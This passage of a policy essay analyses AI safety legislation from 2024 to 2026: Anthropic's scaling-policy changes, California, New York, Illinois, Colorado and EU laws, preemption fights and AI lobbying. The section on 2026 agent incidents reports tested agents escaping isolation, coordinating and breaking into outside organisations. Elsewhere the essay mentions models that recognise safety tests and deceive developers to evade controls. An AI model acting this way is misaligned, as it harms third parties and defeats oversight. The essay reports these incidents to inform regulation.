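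The latest dispute began in 2020, when the EPA left the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2024, under a new president, it cut the limit to 9, as ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) recounts. Republican attorneys general from 24 states and a coalition of industry groups sued. After another change of president, the EPA asked the court in November 2025 to strike down its own rule, according to Utility Dive. It argued that the 2024 decision had skipped the thorough review that Congress requires, as the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur* explains.

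On 26 June 2026 the court unanimously upheld the limit of 9. The EPA's request would have let it avoid the ordinary process for rescinding a rule (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). To return to 12, the agency now has to propose a new rule, invite comments and justify the change.

The decision may also make loosening easier. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against the 2024 rule, the court held that the EPA can revise a limit between the five-yearly reviews without completing a thorough review. The law firm Bracewell (2026) expects this to give the current EPA more freedom to reopen existing limits. A legislature that wanted to allow this shortcut only for tightening would have to write that into the law, for example by requiring a full review before a regulator weakens a limit.

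### What doubt does to investment

A commitment can also affect firms before it takes effect, if they believe it. Suppose a firm can install safety equipment now for 10, or wait and install it in a hurry for 16 if the rule takes effect. If the chance of that is *p*, waiting costs 16*p* on average, so installing early is cheaper only if *p* is above 62.5%.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated what power companies believed about the EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards for coal-fired power plants, which the agency completed in 2012. Extensions let many plants wait until 2016 to comply. The companies had reason to doubt the rule would survive, because several states challenged it and a court had already struck down an earlier federal mercury rule.

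Some states had their own mercury rules, which faced few serious legal challenges. Gowrisankaran and colleagues assumed that owners of generating units under those rules were sure the rules would be enforced. They compared how often units under the state and federal rules closed or installed controls, allowing for differences in costs and profits. If units under the federal rule did so less often than those differences could explain, their owners probably doubted that it would be enforced.

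| Year | Estimated chance of enforcement, as companies saw it |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 100% |
| 2013 | 74% |
| 2014 | 43% |
| 2015 | Almost 100% |

The estimate was lowest in 2014, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. In 2015 the court found the EPA's justification inadequate, but the rule stayed in force while the agency worked on a better justification. Units under the federal rule were much more likely to close or install controls in 2012 and 2015 than in the two years between. The 2014 estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 18 percentage points, and it is 30% in a version of the model with different cost assumptions. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also advise caution about the 100% estimate for 2012.

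The cost made companies hesitate. Installing controls to meet the federal rule cost an estimated $883 million per unit, while the average unit made about $17 million a year. A company that installed them could not recover the money if the rule was later overturned.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues simulated what would have happened if companies had learned in 2012 whether the rule would apply, with the overall chance of enforcement held at 79%. Removing the doubt would have raised profits by $1.39 billion, but it would also have raised pollution by 6.6%, causing between $652 million and $1.78 billion of extra damage.

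Pollution rose because many units were close to shutting down. In one of the study's examples, the owner expects a unit to earn $50 million but faces an even chance of having to spend $200 million on controls. Staying open would lose $50 million on average, so the owner closes the unit. If the owner knew in advance whether the rule would apply, the unit would close only when it did, and half the time it would stay open and keep polluting. Uncertainty therefore led some owners to close units they would have kept open if they had known the rule would fail.

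The result reverses where firms are unlikely to leave the market. Leading AI developers are growing fast and few would close over an audit requirement, so doubt about whether a stricter rule will come is more likely to make them put off building the testing teams and secure systems it would require. If enough of them wait, they can later argue that nobody is ready to comply, as in Gersbach and Glazer's model. Tradable permits solved that problem for pollution but suit AI poorly, so a credible date for the stricter rule is one of the few remedies.

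### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also commit itself to adopting stricter rules later, but it can usually drop the commitment without anyone else's consent. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set a trigger for stricter safeguards: a model reaching a specified level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the wording that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

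Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. It doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

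The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models. Anthropic had also left largely undefined the safeguards that reaching later levels would trigger.

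Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report another argument for the change. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. They conclude that being honest about these constraints is better than making a promise the company would not keep. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting duties. They argue that a real pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious.

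People also disagree about how binding the old pledge was. From its second version, the policy included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders now consider such commitments worthless.

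The rules for amending the policy help explain why the pledge did not last. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. In terms of the worked example, the people who wanted 9 had no veto in year five. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built but dropped promises about ones it had not, as the models of sunk investment would predict.

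Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a large lead but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or if all relevant competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances.

In November 2026 Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a company can slow down without having promised to, but nobody outside Anthropic could have required this delay, and the company chose its length. In the essay announcing it, Amodei called for legislation but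 still described a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His proposals would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they judged unacceptable, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### When the scheduled rule is the wrong one

The main objection to binding schedules is that they may commit lawmakers to a bad rule. Callander argues that nobody yet knows which regulations AI needs. A law passed in 2026 might require a particular safety test from 2031. By then, models may be able to recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

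A commitment that protects a good rule from its opponents also protects a bad one, though some mistakes would be easy to correct. If the test protects nobody and costs everyone money, the reformer and the governor will both vote to replace it. Mistakes last when a veto player, or a group with influence over one, gains from them, as a company that sells the required test would.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by setting the goal and leaving the method open. The law could require developers to show by a certain date that their models don't give serious help to people making biological weapons, and let an agency decide what counts as adequate evidence. In the Clean Air Act, Congress similarly set the standard of protection and left the EPA to set the numerical limits on pollution.

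A law can also tie the stricter duty to evidence instead of a date. Audits might become compulsory once a model passes a specified test of dangerous capability, or once developers report a certain number of serious incidents. The duty would never take effect if the danger didn't appear. Anthropic has proposed a similar "regulatory ladder" for governments, with policies that become stricter as risks grow.

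Such triggers are hard to write. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A trigger based on an incident count also gives developers a reason to report fewer incidents.

The effect of a trigger therefore depends largely on who decides that it has been met and what happens when the evidence is unclear. If officials must prove that a model is dangerous, ambiguous test results will leave the old rule in place, as happened with industrial chemicals under the 1976 act. The law could instead start the stricter duty on a fixed date unless an independent body finds that the models are still well below the dangerous level. Ambiguous evidence would then lead to tightening, and developers would have a reason to pay for better tests.

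## The record of AI safety law from 2024 to 2026

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, but none had since added a major duty for developers. Over the same period, lawmakers in New York, Colorado and the European Union cut or postponed duties they had already enacted. California's leaders were preparing much stricter rules, but had started only after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

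### California's veto, compromise and auditor laws

SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and be able to shut down their models, and it would have clarified their liability for harm, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it could hold back innovation. He also objected that it based strict standards on a model's size, with too little regard for whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) announced that experts would help design workable rules and that he would return to the subject with the legislature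 in its next session.

California had no law of this kind before the veto, so the veto was neither a stall nor a reversal. It is still evidence about the alternative to a modest law, because a strict bill passed both chambers and then failed at the governor's desk. In 2025 Wiener could therefore wait for a new governor or write a bill that Newsom would sign. He wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

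In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with Californian law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or audit a company if a financial interest in it would impair their judgement, and they must keep their reports for ten years. Auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks may also apply for a state credential as an "independent verification organisation".

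These laws tighten the rules for auditors without changing developers' duties, but they may still increase demand for audits. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI model, a court may consider that the company had an audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case under SB 813, Mondaq reports. A company that expects lawsuits could therefore choose to pay for an optional audit. Auditors would then have an established business, and more money to spend on lobbying, before any legislator proposed to make audits compulsory.

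### New York cuts a strict bill to California's pattern

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than anything California has enacted. It barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains. It also covered smaller models trained on the output of a covered model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

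New York's governor has unusual power over a bill after it passes. By custom, legislators do not send it to her until she asks for it, so she can wait until the end of the year to decide. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* describes how she can also negotiate changes, called "chapter amendments", with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. Governor Kathy Hochul used both powers. Her opening proposal matched California's SB 53 almost word for word, and for a time she treated it as her best offer, according to City & State (2025). Legislative leaders won some changes. She signed the act in December 2025 on condition that they adopt the amendments, and signed the amended version in March 2026.

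| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Test for the fullest duties | Computing used in training | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

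Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments delayed the act's enforcement until January 2027. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, developers must still publish safety plans but no longer have to do so before releasing a model.

In the veto-player example, the reformer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer and got a law much stricter than the governor's ideal. In New York, Governor Hochul in effect made the offer, and the result was close to her proposal. Her stated objection to the original bill was that it put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

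Formally, the amendments were a reversal, because they removed a ban and cut penalties that she had signed into law three months earlier. But she had signed only because legislators had agreed to the changes, so the episode can also be seen as a negotiation over a first law.

The New York case counts against one argument for supporting modest laws. The LessWrong essay on weak regulations argued that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was competing with a stronger bill. That was true of SB 53 within California, but New York's governor used it to replace a stronger bill that had passed both chambers. She might still have weakened or vetoed the bill without SB 53 to copy, but SB 53 gave her a finished text and the argument that developers should face similar rules in both states.

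The amended act goes further than SB 53 in some ways, which may include what the legislators won back. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to write rules, so New York can tighten some requirements without another vote in the legislature. The office has already told large developers in its guidance to submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

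New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A $55 million research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' safety plans, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce AI law. These bodies give New York more capacity to supervise developers than the penalties alone suggest, but the state has not yet used it because the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

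### Illinois requires audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law imposes duties similar to those in California and New York and also requires independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the yearly audits begin in 2028.

This is Illinois's first AI safety law, so it can't be a case of tightening. But it commits the state to tightening later, because it already sets the date for the audits.

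The Illinois audits may also reduce opposition to an audit requirement in California. SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to avoid duplicate work, including by letting companies reuse audits they obtained under substantially similar requirements elsewhere. If Illinois audits qualify, developers that already pay for them would lose less from a Californian requirement and have less reason to fight it. Pahle and colleagues described how an early policy can lower the cost of a later one, and here the early policy would be another state's.

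### Colorado replaces its act before it takes effect

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, medical treatment or insurance. Developers of these systems and large businesses using them would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, assess risks regularly and publish detailed information about how they used AI. These duties were heavier than SB 53's and applied to many more companies.

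The requirements in Colorado's AI act never took effect. In 2025 the legislature delayed the start date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice then challenged the act in court, and in April 2026 Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. The next month, legislators replaced most of the act with SB 26-189, which mainly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system is making a major decision about them, and to explain more on request if the decision goes against them.

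Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told a committee that the first could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending to influence AI policy (Westword, 2026). He also said the new bill responded to the Trump administration taking a different direction on AI regulation. He was unhappy with the result, which he said had "no testing, no requirements".

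Supporters described the new bill as a hard-won compromise. Governor Jared Polis had convened a task force on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and the task force's draft became most of the bill. Adam Fox, a task force member from a consumer health group, told the committee that all sides had made concessions and warned that changes could upset the balance. The Chamber's president, also a task force member, praised the process.

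The two accounts are compatible. A consumer group may accept a bill as the best available because business has made a stronger one impossible, so Fox's support is weak evidence that he preferred the new law to the old one. But Rodriguez had a reason to blame outside money and the federal government for the defeat of his own law, and some of the opposition may have come from businesses that found the duties unclear or costly. The task force did not hold all its meetings in public, so it is hard to know who conceded what.

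The bill made one significant change to the task force's draft, which allowed companies accused of a violation up to 90 days to correct it before facing action. The bill cut this to 60 days and ended the right to correct violations in 2030 unless legislators renewed it. Because this sunset clause applies to a concession to industry, enforcement would become stricter if legislators did nothing.

Colorado is often the main example of AI regulation going backwards. Its legislature started with an ambitious law and then retreated from it, so the case doesn't show a modest law failing to lead to a stricter one. Colorado's law is still stricter than it was before 2024, when the state had no general duty to disclose automated decisions.

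### The European Union delays some duties and keeps others

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. From August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, had to meet documentation and copyright duties, and those with the most capable models also had to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin in August 2026, as were most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Duties for AI built into products like medical devices were due to begin in August 2027.

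The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that became law on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties six days before the first of them would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The amendments also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The Omnibus was therefore a reversal for high-risk systems but a tightening for the newly banned uses.

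The Commission proposed the delay, and the Council and Parliament agreed, so no veto player defended the original dates. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. Committees that include industry experts write many of these standards. This resembles the hold-up problem, in which a rule becomes unaffordable because nobody has prepared for it. But slow committees are common, so the late standards are not evidence that companies deliberately caused the delay.

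The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give officials no power to withdraw a model.

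This is the clearest example in the record of a stricter stage arriving as lawmakers had planned. The developers had already been subject to the underlying duties for a year, so many had done much of the work. The hiring and credit companies that benefited from the delay had only had to comply with the act's early general rules. Four months is too little time to tell how strictly the Commission will use its new powers.

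### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The bill contained no federal AI rules to replace them. Congress had essentially never before blocked state regulation of a subject without regulating it nationally, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

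The sponsors avoided the Senate's 60-vote requirement by using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. To fit the procedure, they tied the ban to federal money for broadband. A state that accepted part of a new $500 million fund would have risked its share of a $42.5 billion programme if it kept regulating AI. This would have put the most pressure on poorer rural states, which tend to regulate less. Montana's expected share of the larger programme equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

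Republican governors, attorneys general and activists objected to the ban, many because they distrusted large technology companies or wanted to protect states' powers. Sponsors offered to cut the ban to five years and exempt some child-safety laws, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and a Democrat proposed deleting it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July 2025 (ABC News, *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*).

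Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Several had backed the ban until shortly before the vote and had little reason to defend it once its defeat was clear. Some opponents wanted a national standard and objected only to a ban with nothing in its place. The vote therefore left open whether Congress would accept preemption as part of a federal safety law.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws and creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so his administration also published a framework for federal legislation in March 2026. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called the framework a wish list for a bill that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass.

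Congress had enacted no preemption by early December 2026, but federal pressure had contributed to a reversal in Colorado. The Justice Department joined the suit against the state's AI law, and Rodriguez cited federal policy when he introduced the replacement. Other states went ahead with their own laws. A lawsuit is much narrower than preemption by Congress, because the government needs a legal argument against each law, and a state willing to fight can keep its law while the case continues.

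### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

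Newsom responded on 18 September, in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited the agents' attacks, along with apparent attempts by people to use AI to make biological weapons. The order brought forward work on the auditor laws and asked state officials and experts to consider four changes:

- placing independent auditors inside large developers' laboratories
- having such auditors verify developers' safety plans and risk reports
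- requiring a "kill switch" that can shut a model down, and checking that it works
- making developers report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The last item exposed a gap in SB 53. New York's amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, lists four kinds of serious incident, and California's law uses the same four. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe that has caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the fourth covers agents that escape a hacking test and attack a real company. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months at the time of the July attack, and Newsom was already asking how to change its definition.

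Governor Newsom's experts proposed going further in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises their proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input, known as *recursive self-improvement*.

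The detailed recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They also address the concern that auditors depend on the companies they check. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a METR employee told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting companies choose their own.

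None of this was law in early December. California's two-year legislative session had ended on 30 November, and every unfinished bill had died, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The new legislature was due to meet briefly on 7 December and return on 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra was to become governor. Becerra promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Newsom planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before legislators passed anything. Early preparation would make it harder for opponents to argue later that the state isn't ready to enforce the rules.

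Newsom's change of position is unusually good evidence for the veto-player account because the veto message and the two orders record his views before and after. Researchers therefore don't have to infer his preferences from the vote they are trying to explain, which is the problem Ganghof worried about. His motives are less clear, since he is widely expected to run for president and may have been responding to voters as much as to new evidence about the risk. In February Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor. They returned under Newsom seven months later, though so far only as a proposal.

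The White House also responded to the shock. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described it as a plan for companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies that hire auditors under the accord would have less to lose from a later law requiring them to do so, but opponents of such a law can now argue that the companies are already doing what it would require.

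### What the next Congress may change

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will control which bills come to a vote, so a law that only blocks state regulation is much less likely than it was in 2025. A strict federal law would still be difficult to pass, because it would need at least four Republican senators to end debate and then the president's signature. Democrats would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 31 more in the House to override a veto if every member voted.

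Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would require audits and disclosure where companies use AI to build AI with little human involvement. It would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California, New York and Illinois could still go further. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by early December. Wiener, who won a seat in the House, has also promised to introduce an AI safety bill.

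Courts may be a bigger threat to state laws than Congress is. Wiblin, who supports the proposed Californian rules, reached that conclusion about them in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. A power to shut down a model would give developers more grounds to sue than a duty to publish a plan does, so stricter laws are more exposed to legal challenge.

### Tightening or spread

The table classifies each change to the laws by its effect on what was already in force or enacted.

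| Place | Change | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, 2025 | First law |
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | Tightening for auditors only |
| California | SB 53's duties since the July 2026 incidents | Stall so far |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed 2025 | First law |
| New York | RAISE amendments, 2026 | Reversal, agreed before signing |
| Illinois | SB 315, 2026 | First law, with a commitment to tightening |
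| Colorado | SB 24-205, 2024 | First law |
| Colorado | Delay in 2025, replacement in 2026 | Two reversals |
| EU | AI Act, 2024 | First law, with a commitment to tightening |
| EU | Powers over general-purpose models, 2026 | Scheduled tightening, on time |
| EU | Digital Omnibus, 2026 | Reversal for high-risk systems, tightening for intimate images |

The new American duties on catastrophic risk have come from one state going further than another. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and Illinois added audits. A company that sells its models nationwide has to meet all three sets of duties, so for that company regulation is getting stricter. This shows that a modest law in one state did not prevent a somewhat stricter one elsewhere, but not that legislators who have passed a modest law are willing to strengthen it.

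The spread of laws from state to state can also produce weaker laws, as it did when Hochul used SB 53 to replace a stricter bill. It also depends on Congress and the courts leaving states free to act. A federal law that displaced all three state laws would remove the gains from spread in one vote. A state that had tightened its own law would at least have shown that its voters and officials wanted the stricter version, even if Congress then displaced it.

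The best American examples of states tightening their own AI rules are laws on chatbots. California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots, then added stronger protections for children in autumn 2026. New York did so about a year after its first law took effect. So legislators can return quickly to a subject when the victims are sympathetic and easy to identify. They have not yet tightened developers' duties on catastrophic risk in the same way.

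All the reversals affected duties that had not started to apply, so companies had less invested in keeping them, as with the workplace chemical limits that a court struck down in 1992. The duties that lawmakers cut were also heavier than those in SB 53, which survived intact, and this supports the incremental strategy in one sense. But New York's legislators started with a strict bill, gave up much of it and still ended with somewhat more than California had. Starting with a strict bill may sometimes win more than starting with a modest one, at least where the governor is willing to bargain rather than veto.

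It is even harder to tell what SB 53 contributed to the proposals now before California. Optimists expected legislators to learn from incident reports what the next law should contain. But in 2026 the public learned about the agents' attacks from Hugging Face and the AI companies, and the state's first yearly summary of reported incidents isn't due until January 2027. The reporting system has therefore had little chance to work as optimists hoped.

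SB 53 shaped the proposals. Two of the four ideas in Newsom's September order would extend its duties, one by having auditors verify the plans it requires and the other by widening its definition of an incident. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, also advised on the November recommendations. But the kill switch and outside audits came from SB 1047, which never became law. A defeated bill can evidently supply ideas for later proposals, much as the FDA already had a draft of a stricter drug law when the 1937 poisonings created support for it.

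Some support for stricter rules seems to have been growing before the July attack. Illinois's regular legislative session ends in May, so its legislators had almost certainly approved audits before the attack, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 were both introduced in 2025. The incidents probably made the Californian bills easier to sign, though.

A better test may come in 2027. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and most states have no law like SB 53. If several states without one go straight to compulsory audits and shutdown powers, an earlier law like SB 53 will look unnecessary once the public is alarmed. If only California, New York and Illinois pass such rules, their earlier laws may have helped, although those states also had legislators who cared about AI risk before most others did. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and the New York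 and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. US drug law had not tightened two years after its first act, so it may be too early to judge AI safety law.

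## How AI companies and their opponents behave in politics

Most models that predict a stall assume that the AI industry acts as a single lobby, always wants weaker rules, gets them by outspending its opponents, and works by pressuring politicians. Evidence from the 2026 midterm elections and the companies' policy statements contradicts part of each assumption. These assumptions are more accurate for disputes over who may regulate AI than for disputes over what the largest developers must disclose.

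### Rival developers on opposite sides

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a network of *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal regulation and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

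Public First started a few months later as a counterweight. It supports stricter rules and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* But HR NEWS (2026), summarising an Intercept investigation, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, so other donors may have paid for much of the advertising.

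NDTV Profit published these results just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The total for Public First is the group's own figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

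A group can match Leading the Future's win rate without changing the outcome of any race. Suppose it backs 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning each and eight with a 50% chance each. It should expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, including many with little record on AI. Public First backed fewer candidates and spent more on each, so its lower win rate may only mean that it chose harder races.

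Safe seats can still have close primaries, and most of the money went to those. By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while contested general-election races had received only 5% of their direct spending, according to the analysis that HR NEWS summarises. A fair measure of either network's influence would compare its candidates' results in those primaries with the results they would have had without the money, but nobody can observe the latter.

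Winning candidates don't always share the positions of the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Its Democratic arm endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Sam Liccardo, a California congressman whose priority in AI policy is catastrophic risk.

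### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Leading the Future, which had named him its first target, spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher, another state legislator, led Bores 39.1% to 35%.

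The AI group that spent more therefore lost. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million promoting Lasher, who also had the support of Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman. A group founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million for Bores, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. These sums add up to about $18 million on Lasher's side and $15 million to $17 million on Bores's. We can't tell from this race whether AI money caused Bores's defeat, and some observers thought the attacks helped him by making him better known.

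The spending may have mattered more as a warning to other politicians. Molly White, a researcher who criticises the technology industry, told WUWM that the winning side would use its victories to threaten other candidates. A legislator in another state who sees $8 million spent against a politician who wrote a safety law may decide not to write one, an effect that would not show up in a count of wins and losses.

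The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's employees objected strongly after the primary, and Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. So even a single company can be divided, as OpenAI was when its president funded a campaign that many of its staff opposed.

### Why a firm may want a rule that costs it money

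A costly rule can raise a firm's profits if it costs the firm's competitors more. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) models two firms that offer contributions to a policymaker, who sets the level of regulation before the firms compete to sell the same product. Regulation raises both firms' unit costs, but by different amounts. A firm loses sales when its own costs rise and gains sales when its rival's costs rise. In the model, its profits increase overall if the rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own.

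Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is 30 minus the total number of units sold, and that production costs nothing without the rule.

| Amount the rule adds to each unit's cost | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 |
| 1 for A, 5 for B | 121 | 49 |
| 4 for A, 5 for B | 81 | 64 |

Firm A would lobby for the rule in the second row and against the one in the third, although firm B's cost per unit is the same in both. In the second row, the firms disagree about the rule because of profit, and they could still hold the same view of the danger it addresses.

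The model also covers markets where some sellers escape the rule. If there are *N* firms and *M* of them must comply, a firm that complies gains when the average extra cost of its regulated rivals is more than

*N / (M − 1)*

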